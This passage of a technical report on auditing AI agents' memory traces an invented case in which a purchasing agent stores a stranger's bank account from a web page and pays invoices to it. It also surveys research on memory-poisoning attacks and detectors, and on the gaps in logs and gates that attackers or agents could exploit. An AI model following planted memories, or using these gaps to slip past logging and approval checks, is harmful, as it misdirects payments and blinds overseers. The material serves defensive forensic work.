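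If a gate checked the action, the log should hold the gate's verdict, the version of its rules and the label it relied on. If a person approved the action, the log should also hold what the screen displayed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many failures come from how people delegate work and oversee it. If an entry holds only an employee's name and the word "approved", nobody can tell whether the employee saw that the account number came from a web page.

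### The supplier payment as a log

Here is part of an invented log for the Norvale case. It leaves out entries that don't bear on the payment.

| No. | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1201 | 3 March, 10:41 | Write | mem-0416: web page, saved copy 9c1e. Writer: browsing tool |
| 1202 | 3 March, 10:41 | Classification | mem-0416: "outside content". Label rules, version 3 |
| 1203 | 3 March, 10:42 | Write | mem-0417: Norvale's new account, 4471. Writer: purchasing agent. Made from mem-0416 |
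| 1204 | 3 March, 10:42 | Classification | mem-0417: "outside content". Label rules, version 3. Content screen, version 1.8: harmless, confidence 0.91 |
| 1377 | 15 March, 18:00 | Write | mem-0452: summary of supplier details. Writer: purchasing agent. Made from mem-0417 and 29 other notes |
| 1378 | 15 March, 18:00 | Classification | mem-0452: "agent". Label rules, version 4 |
| 1379 | 15 March, 18:01 | Deletion | mem-0417 and 29 other notes. Reason: merged into mem-0452 |
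| 1590 | 20 March, 08:30 | Change | mem-0452: ranking weight from 1.000 to 1.165. Reason: one good outcome |
| 1650 | 24 March, 09:14 | Retrieval | Query: "Norvale bank details". Results: mem-0452, version 1 (0.88); mem-0298, version 2 (0.61); mem-0131, version 1 (0.40) |
| 1651 | 24 March, 09:14 | Decision | Used retrieval 1650. Prompt: saved copy 77ad. Model: February release. Output: pay invoice 311 to account 4471. Gate rules, version 7: allowed, origin is "agent". Human approval: none |
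| 1652 | 24 March, 09:15 | Action | Followed decision 1651. Payment to account 4471, bank reference 80213 |
| 1703 | 27 March, 11:05 | Write | mem-0466: payment sheet for Norvale. Made from mem-0452 |
| 1811 | 31 March, 14:20 | Retrieval | Query: "pay Norvale invoice 318". Result: mem-0466, version 1 (0.93) |
| 1812 | 31 March, 14:20 | Decision | Used retrieval 1811. Output: pay invoice 318 to account 4471. Gate rules, version 7: allowed, origin is "agent". Human approval: none |
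| 1813 | 31 March, 14:21 | Action | Followed decision 1812. Payment to account 4471, bank reference 80977 |

To trace the payment backwards, the investigator looks up the reference number from the bank statement, 80213, and finds entry 1652. That entry leads to decision 1651, whose saved prompt contains the account number, and then to retrieval 1650. Suppose that only one of the three memories returned, the summary mem-0452, mentions the account. Entry 1377 lists the summary's thirty parents. None of them are still in the agent's memory, but the log has their text, and only mem-0417 contains 4471. Its parent is mem-0416, the web page, and the company has a saved copy.

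The investigator also finds out why the gate didn't stop the payment. The note was labeled "outside content", but the summary made from it was labeled "agent". The company had moved from version 3 of its label rules to version 4 after the note was labeled and before the summary was. If version 4 labels every summary according to its writer, the fault affects more than Norvale, and the investigator can search for every memory that version 4 classified.

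The forward trace starts from the web page and collects everything that may have come from it:

1. Begin with mem-0416.
2. Add every memory that lists a collected memory as a parent, and repeat until there are no more to add. This gives mem-0417, mem-0452 and mem-0466.
3. Find every retrieval that returned any of them, then the decisions that used those retrievals and the actions that followed.

This trace finds the payment of 24 March and a second one, of 31 March, which Norvale may not have noticed yet. It can also include too much. If the agent had paid another supplier with the summary in its prompt, the trace would list that payment too, although the false account number probably didn't affect it. The trace covers only what is in the log, so if the agent had copied 4471 into the supplier database, the investigator would have to continue in the database's own records.

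Real logs are seldom this tidy, and there is little evidence of how well such traces work in practice. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets for tracing what agents do and found none that tests the whole chain.

### Retrieval receipts

Entry 1650 links the memory to the payment, so someone who wanted to hide the cause might change it. A retrieval receipt protects the entry with a signed statement of which memories the search returned, in what order and in what version. *MutMem* builds its receipts from a Merkle tree.

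For each returned memory, the software makes an entry *E* with the memory's identifier, a hash of its current text, its version state, hashes that tie it to its signed history, and some calibration data. It then builds the tree with one formula for entries and another for pairs:

*L*ᵢ = *H*(0, *E*ᵢ)

*N*(*a*, *b*) = *H*(1, *a*, *b*)

The 0 and 1 are single bytes at the start of the input. They prevent anyone from passing off a pair of combined hashes as a memory's entry. For the three memories in entry 1650, the root is

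*R* = *N*(*N*(*L*₀, *L*₁), *L*₂)

Swapping the first two memories changes the root because *N*(*L*₁, *L*₀) differs from *N*(*L*₀, *L*₁). Replacing version 1 of the summary with a later version changes *L*₀, and therefore the root. An empty result also has a fixed root, so a receipt can show that a search found nothing.

The system's housekeeper account then signs an event that contains the root, the number of results, the list of entries and a hash of the search command. The company can later prove to Norvale that mem-0452 was the first result by disclosing its entry and two hashes, *L*₁ and *L*₂, without revealing the other two memories. If the software can't verify a memory's history during the search, the search fails and returns nothing.

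Saidi verified all 200 receipts from the poisoning test, but the tampering tests he describes altered the records of ranking weights, not the receipts. A receipt also covers only what left the memory store. In the supplier case, it would show that the search returned the summary, but the investigator would still need the saved prompt to confirm that the model received it. The memory system signs its own receipts, so a receipt is only as trustworthy as that system's key.

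### Events that nobody logged

Signatures don't reveal missing entries. An investigator who finds no retrieval in the log before a payment needs to know whether none took place or one went unrecorded.

Sequence numbers help reveal deletions. If somebody removes entry 1650, the log jumps from 1649 to 1651. For this to work with memory, one counter has to cover all sessions. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format that links the records of a session in a hash chain but starts a new chain for every session. Removing one record breaks its chain, but somebody could remove the whole session of 3 March and leave the chain of 24 March intact. This gap is serious for memory because an agent writes a note in one session and uses it in another. Sharif recommends, but doesn't require, keeping a closing hash of each session in a separate system, which would reveal the loss.

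Numbering the entries doesn't reveal actions that were never logged. If the agent pays an invoice without writing an entry, the next entry takes the next number and leaves no gap. The remedy is to have another program do the logging. In Sharif's format, a gateway between the agent and its tools can write each record before forwarding the request, and sign the record with the gateway's own key. The format defines five levels of trust in an agent's identity. Agents may log their own actions at the lowest two levels, and the format recommends an independent recorder at the other three.

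The gateway has to be the only route to the tools. If the payment service refuses requests from anywhere else, the agent can't pay without leaving a log entry. The memory store must also refuse requests from anywhere else, or the agent could search it without leaving an entry. Even then, the gateway records only what passes through it. If the supplier note was already in the model's prompt from earlier in the session, the model could use it again without a new search, and only the saved prompt would show this.

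An investigator can also compare the log with records that outsiders keep. The bank statement lists every payment, so a payment with no matching log entry proves that the log is incomplete. The investigator can't check retrievals this way, because no outsider sees them.

The company usually runs the gateway too and could rewrite and renumber the entire log, so an outside party has to hold the log's root. If the company sends the root and the latest sequence number to an auditor every midnight, it can still alter the entry for the 24 March payment from 09:15 until midnight that day. Sending the root every hour would cut that window to an hour at most. With the roots from two nights, the auditor can also ask for a proof that the later log contains the earlier one unchanged. *MutMem* credits this kind of proof to Crosby and Wallach, who studied logs kept by an untrusted party.

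According to Sharif, hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, while getting a timestamp from an outside authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so he recommends batching the timestamp requests. He also suggests keeping a second, append-only copy of the log with someone other than the agent's operator, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, and comparing the two copies every hour or day.

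A root held by an outside auditor can reveal changes made to the log after the company sent the root, but not events that were already missing. If the gateway failed to record an event on 3 March, the root that the auditor received that night matches a log without that event.

### What existing specifications ask for

A company can base its list of fields on three existing documents. Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard. Version 01 appeared on 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* is advice for customers who build agents on Amazon's cloud service. The EU's AI Act is law, and its Articles 12, 19 and 26 deal with logs.

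| | Sharif's draft | AWS's guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory writes and retrievals | No event types of their own | Advises logging access to memory | Not mentioned |
| Exact text shown to the model | Hash only, optional | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Record of authorisation before a payment | Required for high-risk systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Protection against changes | Hash chain required, signatures optional | Authentication codes for sensitive records | Not mentioned |
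| How long to keep logs | 12 months recommended for high-risk systems, 6 for others | The company decides | At least 6 months for high-risk systems |

Sharif's draft is strongest on timing. Every record must state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, the recorder must log the authorisation before any payment and should log the result in a second record. An entry written after the payment can't show an investigator that any check took place beforehand.

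The draft defines seven types of event, including tool calls, decisions and errors, but none for writing or retrieving a memory. A company could log a memory search as a tool call and the result as a tool response. But to protect privacy, the draft bans raw inputs and outputs from its records and uses hashes instead. An investigator with only a hash of the query could test a guess at its wording but couldn't read it. The company may keep the originals in a separate system, and an audit of memory would then depend on that system.

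In an example in the draft, a payment agent runs a sanctions check, approves a £500 transfer and makes it, and six records document the process. The records include the amount, the model's version, the policy that applied and a confidence of 0.97. The details the agent sent to the payment tool, which would include the recipient's account, appear only as a hash, so a reader would have to look them up elsewhere.

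An auditor should also be careful with the draft's "trust level", which describes how well an agent has proved its identity. Higher numbers are better. In MemLineage, the trust level describes where a memory came from, and higher numbers are worse. A log that combined the two could show a 3 in both fields with nearly opposite meanings.

Amazon's AgentCore Memory service marks outdated memories as invalid instead of deleting them, so an investigator could still recover the thirty notes that went into the summary. Amazon notes in its guidance that this history can't show whether someone changed a record outside the normal process. For sensitive records, it advises adding a shared-key authentication code when writing and checking it when reading. It also advises logging memory access events, with alarms for searches in another user's memory and for unusually frequent writes. The guidance doesn't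 list the fields that each event should contain.

According to AWS, checking the integrity of memories when the agent reads them catches poisoning attempts before the data affects a decision. That holds for memories that someone altered after the agent stored them, but not for the supplier note, which the agent stored itself. The guidance treats screening inputs as a separate practice.

### What the EU AI Act requires

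Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these logs should help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help providers monitor it after sale, and help the organisations that use it monitor its operation. The text doesn't list the events or fields that every system has to record. appliedAI Institute's *record keeping*, a guide for engineers, also notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

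Article 12 does set a minimum for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Such a system must be able to record when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Sharif's draft includes a checklist that presents these four items as if they applied to high-risk systems in general. He also cites Article 12 for a duty to follow recognised standards and for the six-month retention period, but the article contains neither.

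The six-month minimum comes from two other articles. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (the companies that supply a high-risk system) to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. The European Commission's *Article 26* has the same rule for deployers (the organisations that use the system). Each duty covers only the logs that party controls. If a software supplier hosted the purchasing agent's memory, for example, the supplier might control the logs instead of the manufacturer. Both texts predate the July 2026 amendments, so a company should check them against the current consolidated version.

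Those amendments, often called the Omnibus, postponed the duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), all three articles apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. A system already in service by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably fall outside them.

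None of the three articles requires signatures, hash chains or any other form of tamper evidence. Vendors can easily give a different impression, as TensorTrail does in *EU AI Act Article 12*, a product page that answers legal questions about the article by pointing to the product's hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures. These features may well make a log more convincing, but a company could meet the wording of Article 12 without them. Technical standards might require more, but they are late, and the European Union gave the delay as one reason for the amendments.

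Six months may also be too short for an agent with memory. If the company deleted each entry after six months, the entries of 3 March would disappear in early September, while the summary could stay in the agent's memory for years. If the agent then used the summary to pay another Norvale invoice in October, the log would show that the agent had retrieved the summary, but not that the account number came from a web page. Unless another law requires earlier deletion, the company should keep the write and classification entries for as long as the memory or anything made from it remains in use, and then long enough for someone to complain.

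## Whether a retrieved memory caused the action

The log leads the investigator from the bank statement back to the web page. It doesn't establish that the agent paid the account ending 4471 because of what was in its memory. The summary of 15 March, mem-0452, could be related to the payment in four ways:

| Relation | Evidence | Does a complete signed log settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory contained the summary | Write entry 1377 | Yes |
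| A search returned it before the payment | Retrieval entry 1650 and its receipt | Yes |
| The model had it in the prompt | Saved prompt in entry 1651 | Yes |
| It changed what the agent did | No entry | No |

The last relation compares the payment with what the agent would have done without the summary, and a log contains only what happened.

It is harder to tell whether a retrieved memory caused an action when the log omits the prompts. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied logs that list only an agent's tool calls. These logs show the order of events but not whether one event used the result of another. In one experiment, the agent looked up harmless memories before 12 of 40 successful attacks, but the malicious instruction had reached the prompt by another route. In another, the model may have requested a memory lookup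 and a draft e-mail in the same response in up to 140 of 324 sessions. It would then have written the draft before receiving the lookup result, even though the log lists the lookup first. A saved prompt for every decision resolves both cases because it shows what information the model had when it acted.

### Memories that the model saw and ignored

A memory can reach the model and have no effect. Leong planted an example of past work in the memory of an agent running on GPT-4.1. In the example, a routine task included an e-mail to an outside address. The software put the example into the prompt in all 360 trials, usually as the top search result. How often the agent copied it depended on the task:

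| Task | Agent followed the planted example |
|---|---|
| Meeting follow-up | 60 of 60 |
| Incident report | 58 of 60 |
| Budget and expenses | 18 of 60 |
| Work for a client | 3 of 60 |
| Project status | 2 of 60 |
| Compliance report | 0 of 60 |

Retrieval receipts and saved prompts would look much the same for all 360 trials, but the agent followed the example in only 141. Because the rates run from 0% to 100%, an investigator can't apply an average from a published test to the Norvale payment.

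The model may also ignore a warning about a memory. *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Argha's abstract for a talk planned for late October 2026, reports a test at the software company Arcade.dev. When the agent was given a notice that another agent had written its stored context and that the context might be out of date, one kind of contamination fell from 88.8% to 33.3%. The abstract gives no sample size, model or definition of contamination, so the figures are hard to compare with other results. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* calls the change "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary", which seems fair if a third of cases are still contaminated. The models in Zhan and colleagues' study also often took the prohibited action even when the memory named its source.

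If the prompt had labeled the supplier summary "outside content", the log would show that the model received the label, but not whether it relied on the summary any less as a result.

### Running the decision again

The most direct test is to repeat the decision without the memory. Suppose the investigator restores the saved prompt of 24 March and connects the agent to an imitation payment tool, so that no money moves. The prompt also contains a message in which a colleague asks whether 4471 is Norvale's new account, so the agent could find the number without the summary. The investigator runs the decision 20 times with the summary and 20 times without it:

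| Prompt | Runs | Payments to 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| With the summary | 20 | 18 |
| Without the summary | 20 | 3 |

The payment rate falls from 90% to 15%. If the summary made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a million. The size of the effect is less certain, because with 20 runs in each condition, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 46 to 87 percentage points.

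The investigator can also use these rates to judge whether the summary caused the one payment that took place. Of 100 decisions like that of 24 March, 90 would end in a payment to 4471 with the summary and 15 without it. At most 15 of the 90 payments would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 75 of them, or 83%, depended on the summary. The investigator can report that the summary probably caused the payment. The reruns don't exclude other causes, since removing the colleague's message might lower the rate too. The investigator has to learn from the records, not the reruns, where the summary got the number.

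A single rerun would be a poor test. At these rates, the agent would pay 4471 about one time in seven even without the summary, and the investigator would then wrongly conclude that the summary had not caused the payment.

How the investigator removes the memory also matters. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automates this test using two methods. When there is a log of the retrieved memories, it can delete one from the recorded prompt. Otherwise, it deletes the memory from the store and searches again. The new search may retrieve another memory in its place, so this method tests what would have happened if the agent had never stored the summary. Editing the prompt tests only the summary's effect on that day.

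Without the summary, the agent might refuse to pay because it has no firm account number. To check whether the agent takes the number from the summary, the investigator can keep the summary but change 4471 to an invented number. If the agent then pays the invented account, it is following the summary.

### What can go wrong with a rerun

The model may have changed since March. In one of Leong's experiments, the provider reported three different system configurations during 324 runs under the same model name. In another, the rate of false alarms on one group of harmless tasks differed by a factor of about 44 between two dates, because the agents completed the tasks far more often on one of them. Leong couldn't determine why, because neither set of records identified the exact model that had answered. An investigator should alternate runs with and without the memory, so that a change in the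 model affects both groups alike. If the model has changed since 24 March, however, the results will apply to the new model.

A comparison can also mislead if two things change at once, as one of Leong's did. His agents rarely looked up a malicious instruction that was already in the prompt, and he first concluded that they had chosen not to. But the memory store in those sessions didn't contain the instruction. When he kept the prompt fixed and changed only the store, the agent retrieved the instruction in all 108 runs where the store held it and in none of the 108 where it didn't. A second model gave the same result, and Leong withdrew his explanation.

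Long tasks are harder to repeat than a single decision. Without the summary, the agent might telephone Norvale or query a database that it never consulted in March, and the log would contain no response to replay. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their tests because their agent worked in a simulated shop, which could respond to anything it did.

### An automated search for the responsible memory

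An investigator may not know which memory to suspect. Tan and colleagues' MemAudit system tests each retrieved memory in turn and computes

*influence*(*m*) = *harm*(original output) − *harm*(output without *m*)

Harm is 1 if the output contains the attacker's result and 0 if it doesn't. A memory scores 1 if removing it stops the harm. The procedure replays each harmful event once for each memory and adds up the scores over all events, so it needs several events to even out chance variation.

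MemAudit combines this score with a second one, which rises when a memory contradicts others on a similar subject. The default weights are 0.6 for influence and 0.4 for contradiction. It then deletes the memories with the highest totals. Contradiction can justify suspicion, but it isn't evidence that a memory influenced the event. A true note about Norvale's new bank would also contradict the old notes.

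Tan and colleagues tested the system on multiple-choice questions and on the simulated shop, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. Before the deletions, attacks succeeded in 50% to 83% of cases. Deleting by influence alone lowered the range to 28% to 48%, and deleting by contradiction alone lowered it to 32% to 50%. Using both methods together, no attacks succeeded in five of the six combinations of test and model, and 10% succeeded in the sixth.

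Those zeros depend heavily on the weights. When Tan and colleagues gave influence a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded. They don't describe using a separate set of cases to choose 0.6, so another company's memory might need a different value. They also don't report how many harmless memories the system deleted along with the planted ones.

### When two sources gave the same number

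Now change the story. Norvale really has moved to the account ending 4471, and a genuine e-mail from Norvale saying so was in the prompt along with the summary. The investigator runs all four combinations, again with invented counts:

| In the prompt | Payments to 4471 in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Summary and e-mail | 19 |
| E-mail only | 19 |
| Summary only | 18 |
| Neither | 3 |

Removing the summary alone changes nothing, and removing the e-mail alone changes one run in 20. A test that removes one item at a time would rule out both as causes, although the payment rate drops sharply when both are removed. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. The investigator can report that either source was enough and that neither was necessary. The reruns can't show whether the agent used the summary, the e-mail or both on 24 March.

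The payment was still justified, because the e-mail was good evidence for the account number. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influences a decision from what supports it, and observe that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. In this variant the summary happens to be true, but a claim on a stranger's web page is still no reason to pay. The reruns also don't make the summary safe to keep as it is, because without the e-mail in the prompt, the agent would pay on the summary alone in 18 of 20 runs.

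Testing every combination soon requires a lot of runs. At 20 runs per combination, three memories need 160 runs (eight combinations), while 15 memories need 655,360 (32,768 combinations). An investigator can reduce the work by removing memories in groups, such as everything that mentions 4471 or everything derived from the same web page. Account numbers are easy to search for, but if several memories suggest the same action in different words, the investigator may miss one and wrongly conclude that the others didn't cause the action.

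Tan and colleagues ran into this problem when they increased the share of planted memories. On the multiple-choice questions, their system stopped the attacks when planted memories made up 10% of the store. At 20%, one of their tables shows no successful attacks on any model, but their main results show a 10% success rate for DeepSeek. At 25%, attacks succeeded in 40% to 70% of cases, little better than before the deletions, and at 50% they succeeded in at least 90%. In the simulated shop, the system's protection dropped in a similar way between 15% and 24%. They explain that after one planted memory is gone, the others can cause the same harm, and that planted memories that agree with each other no longer look unusual. In such cases, they suggest restoring an earlier version of the store or cleaning all of it.

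### Characteristic sequences of tool calls

Reruns take time, so a company might prefer software that picks out suspicious sessions from the log. Leong built such a detector and first published it as *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*. He used 2,520 runs with nine open-weight models and seven defence settings. In each run, an attacker tried to make the agent store a malicious instruction and then e-mail an outsider in a later session. The attack succeeded in 1,919 runs.

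The simplest version of the detector flags any session in which the agent looks up a memory before sending an e-mail. It flagged 1,879 of the 1,919 successful attacks (97.9%) and 40 of the 601 runs in which no e-mail went to an outsider (6.7%). A classifier using 19 features of the log separated the two groups slightly better. But the runs contained only 22 distinct combinations of those features, and a table of the usual outcome for each combination did equally well.

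The rule works when the agent can get the outsider's address only through a logged memory tool, because it then has to call that tool before it can write to the address. Leong found no exception among 289 successful attacks in eight sets of tests. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the attacks repeated 87 configurations, and none of the eight sets was large enough to rule out exceptions in 10% of cases.

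Harmless work also produces this sequence, for example when an agent looks up a deadline in memory and then e-mails its team. Across 4,160 harmless sessions, the classifier flagged 24.7% of those where the lookup was optional and 57.6% of those where the instructions required it. If one session in a hundred were an attack, even the lower rate would mean about 25 false alarms for each attack the classifier caught. A rule that also checked for an outside recipient still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate e-mails to clients, vendors and auditors. In the current version of the paper, Leong withdraws his recommendation to use the detector as a first filter.

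The detector also misses attacks when the agent's software searches the memory itself and adds the results to the prompt. With GPT-4.1, it flagged all 39 successful attacks in which the agent called a memory tool and none of the 57 in which the software supplied the memory. A company can fill this gap in its records by logging the software's searches, which existing standards for monitoring agents allow.

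Even where the detector works, a retrieval followed by an action doesn't establish that the memory influenced the action. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini retrieved the malicious instruction and then sent an e-mail in all 20 of their runs, but neither ever wrote to the outsider. The purchasing agent would look up Norvale's bank details before either a correct or a false payment. The sequence can only help an investigator choose which sessions to examine.

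### Attention, judges and stated reasons

If the company has access to the model's internal values, the investigator can measure attention, the weights that control how much each part of the prompt contributes to the model's next computation. High attention to the summary would show that the model drew information from it. But the model may have used that information to compare the summary with the e-mail and then relied on the e-mail. The investigator would still need to rerun the model to learn whether the summary changed the payment.

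A second model can instead read the prompt and the output and estimate each memory's contribution, which takes less compute. One method for setting MemLineage's edge weights works this way. In the variant with the e-mail, 4471 appears in both sources, so the second model would have no sound way to choose between them. Its estimates are useful mainly for deciding which memories to remove first.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) took 64 failures caused by planted documents and applied an existing method that assigns blame from logs. The method attributed every failure to the model, although the agents had cited the planted document in their reasoning in 59 of 65 test cases.

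A company should therefore save an agent's reasoning where the model's provider makes it available. Reasoning from before the payment is better evidence than an explanation requested in April. By then the model is answering a new prompt, and its only information about 24 March is what the investigator shows it. It can produce a plausible account from the log, as any other reader of the log could.

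Even the original reasoning is limited evidence, because a model can leave out something that influenced it. Suppose that, in the variant, the agent wrote on 24 March that it was paying the account in Norvale's e-mail. That may accurately describe what it consulted, but the agent made the same payment in 18 of 20 runs without the e-mail, so the payment didn't depend on the stated reason. The summary could still have influenced the payment even if the agent didn't mention it. The investigator can test a stated reason the same way as a memory, by removing the source the agent named and running the decision again.

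## What an audit can establish when origin labels are wrong

In the log for the Norvale payment, the software correctly labelled the web page and the supplier note "outside content". Suppose instead that the company had moved its browsing tool to a new network address, which its label rules still listed as the supplier database. On 3 March, version 3 of the rules would have labelled the page "trusted tool". The note, the summary and the payment sheet would have inherited the label, and the software would have signed every record. On 24 March the gate would have allowed the payment, because an account number from a trusted tool needed no approval.

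### What the log still proves

All the signatures verify, and most of the log is still accurate:

| Question | Answer in the log | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| What text did the software label? | The saved page, hash 9c1e | Yes |
| What assigned the label, and when? | Label rules, version 3, on 3 March at 10:41 | Yes |
| Which memories came from the page? | mem-0417, mem-0452 and mem-0466 | Yes, if the parent lists are complete |
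| Which actions followed? | Payments 80213 and 80977 | Yes |
| Why did the gate allow them? | Origin is "trusted tool" | Yes, the gate used this reason |
| What kind of source was the page? | Trusted tool | No |

The fifth answer is easy to misread because the log correctly records the gate's reason, even though that reason was false. An investigator can report that the gate treated the account number as coming from a trusted tool, but not that the number actually came from one.

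The log also contains a clue to the mistake. Entry 1201 names the browsing tool as the writer of mem-0416, while entry 1202 labels that memory "trusted tool". The company could search for such contradictions every night instead of waiting for a supplier to complain. The search works only if separate programs record the writer and the label. If one program had filled in both from the same faulty address list, entry 1201 would also name the supplier database, and the investigator would have to open the saved page to find the mistake.

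Other wrong labels do not contradict anything in the log. If the real supplier database had copied the stranger's claim, entries 1201 and 1202 would agree, and the investigator would need the database's history to trace the claim further. For this reason, Ouyang and Hou class the output of audited tools as only "semi-trusted".

### Why a signed error can mislead more than a missing label

An investigator who finds a plain text note knows that its origin is uncertain. A signed "trusted tool" label appears to settle the origin, so someone with many payments to check may not investigate further. The gate can fail in the same way. If it refuses payments when the account number has no known origin, it would block a payment based on an unlabelled note but allow one based on the mislabelled note.

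Language models also give weight to a claim of authority. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which eight models answered trivia questions with a note in the prompt saying that a "verified source" supported a particular wrong answer. In seven of them, the note reversed 45% to 88% of the answers the model otherwise got right. The same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert generally misled the models less. The test didn't involve payments or memory labels, but a company that prints "verified" beside a memory gives its model a similar cue.

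Leaving labels out is also risky. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), agents received an outdated note along with other evidence. The experimenters tested all 16 combinations of changes to the note's label, date, stated source and position in the prompt. Removing the label made models of every size rely more on the outdated value, while exaggerating the source's authority made little difference.

The two results seem to conflict on how much a false claim of authority matters, but the cue in the trivia test was an endorsement of one specific answer, while the label in the memory test only marked the text as notes, which was true. A cautious reading is that a model should be given a plain description of the channel, such as "saved by the browsing tool on 3 March", with no wording that suggests the content is reliable.

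### Why the company should sign the label anyway

Suppose the company had kept its labels unsigned and outside the log. After Norvale complained, somebody could have changed the label from "trusted tool" to "outside content". It would look as if the label had been correct and the gate had failed to act on it. The investigator would blame the gate's developers, even though the fault was in the label rules.

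An investigator can establish who or what is responsible for a wrong label if the label was signed and stored in a protected log. The investigator can also rule out a later edit, as long as the signing key was safe and an outsider holds a hash of the log. The version number can be used to find the faulty rule, the person who approved it and every other page the rule mislabelled. One supplier's complaint can therefore help the company find hundreds of bad labels and correct them together.

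*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's reasoning and compares such records to a flight recorder, which doesn't fly the aircraft but which investigators need after a crash. A signed label can help investigators in the same way, as long as nobody treats the signature as evidence that the label is right.

### Ten thousand writes, a hundred of them hostile

The faulty address list mislabelled everything from one channel. A content screen makes scattered mistakes instead, and the value of its alarms depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 memories, 100 of which an attacker planted. The screen flags 83.2% of the planted memories and 1.5% of the harmless ones:

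- It catches 0.832 × 100 ≈ 83 planted memories and admits the other 17.
- It raises 0.015 × 9,900 ≈ 149 false alarms.
- Of its 232 alarms, 83 are right, or about 36%.

The rates are only for illustration. They come from Karunanidhi's tests of Aegis, but from two different versions of the screen, and the figure of one hostile write in a hundred is invented.

In general, if *p* is the share of writes that are hostile, *r* the share of those that the screen catches, and *f* the share of harmless writes that it flags, then

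*share of alarms that are right* = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Because harmless writes are so much more common, a small change in *f* matters a great deal. The version of Aegis that caught 83.2% of indirect attacks flagged 3.5% of harmless text with trigger words, but at most 0.1% of ordinary text:

| Planted memories caught | Harmless memories flagged | Caught | Admitted | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
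|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.2% | 3.5% | 83 | 17 | 347 | 19% |
| 83.2% | 1.5% | 83 | 17 | 149 | 36% |
| 83.2% | 0.1% | 83 | 17 | 10 | 89% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 0 | 100 | 149 | 0% |

If one write in a hundred is hostile and the detection rate is the same, most alarms are correct only if the screen flags fewer than about 0.84% of harmless memories. At the same share of attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms from Leong's detector of suspicious tool calls would be correct. An alarm from such a detector is only a reason to look at a memory, and the log should label the alarm that way.

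The last row of the table covers plain false statements, and Aegis caught none of 360. All 149 alarms are wrong, and the 100 false memories enter the store with a signed verdict of "harmless". About 1.02% of the memories that pass are false, compared with 1% before screening, so passing the screen provides no assurance. Passing did provide some assurance in the earlier example, where only about one in 580 of the memories that passed was hostile.

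The supplier note passed its content screen with a confidence of 0.91. To interpret that number, the investigator needs to know how often the screen has caught false claims of the same kind. If it never has, the 0.91 is no evidence that the account belongs to Norvale.

### The weakest record limits the trace

Suppose an auditor traces a sample of payments back through the records. A trace is successful if it ends at the true origin and correctly identifies what kind of source that was. If the auditor uses only the records, a successful trace needs a correct origin label (*L*), a complete derivation record (*D*) and a complete log (*G*). Every successful trace is therefore among the traces with a correct label, among those with a complete derivation record, and among those with a complete log. It follows that

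*P*(success) ≤ min{ *P*(*L*), *P*(*D*), *P*(*G*) }

If 90% of the traces have a correct label, 80% a complete derivation record and 95% a complete log, at most 80% can succeed. The actual share is probably lower, because it reaches 80% only if every trace with a wrong label or an incomplete log also lacks a complete derivation record. The share is about 68% (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95) if the faults are independent, and 65% if no trace has more than one fault.

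In this example, a company that improved its labels from 90% to 99% would not raise the ceiling. It would do better to work on the derivation records, which have the most gaps when an agent rewrites its notes often. If the software lists all the parents in 95% of rewrites, and the omissions are independent, only 77% of memories rewritten five times have a complete history.

Signatures and hash chains don't increase any of these shares, though they help an auditor detect later changes that would reduce them. Someone who looks beyond the records can exceed the limit, for instance by opening the saved page and seeing that it is a stranger's website. The shares also have to come from the same traces. Labels can be right for 99% of all memories and still be wrong for most claims about bank accounts, and an attacker has good reason to use the channel where the labels are least accurate.

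### Correcting a label and keeping the old one

On 12 April the investigator confirms that mem-0416 came from a stranger's website. If the company simply overwrote "trusted tool", it would destroy the explanation for the gate's decisions. It should append a new entry instead:

```
No. 1902    12 April, 15:10    Classification
memory:      mem-0416
new label:   outside content
replaces:    entry 1202 ("trusted tool")
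reason:      label rules gave the browsing tool's address
             to the supplier database
evidence:    saved copy 9c1e
decided by:  security team
```

The log now shows both the correct label and the label that the gate read on 24 March. *TRACE-CTI* (2026), a system for managing claims about attackers' techniques, handles corrections in much the same way. (Despite its name, it is unrelated to Chang and Chang's format.) If a source proves unreliable, the system adds a record that deactivates the source, recalculates the support for claims that depended on it, and publishes a new version of its database. The old versions still show why each claim was once trusted.

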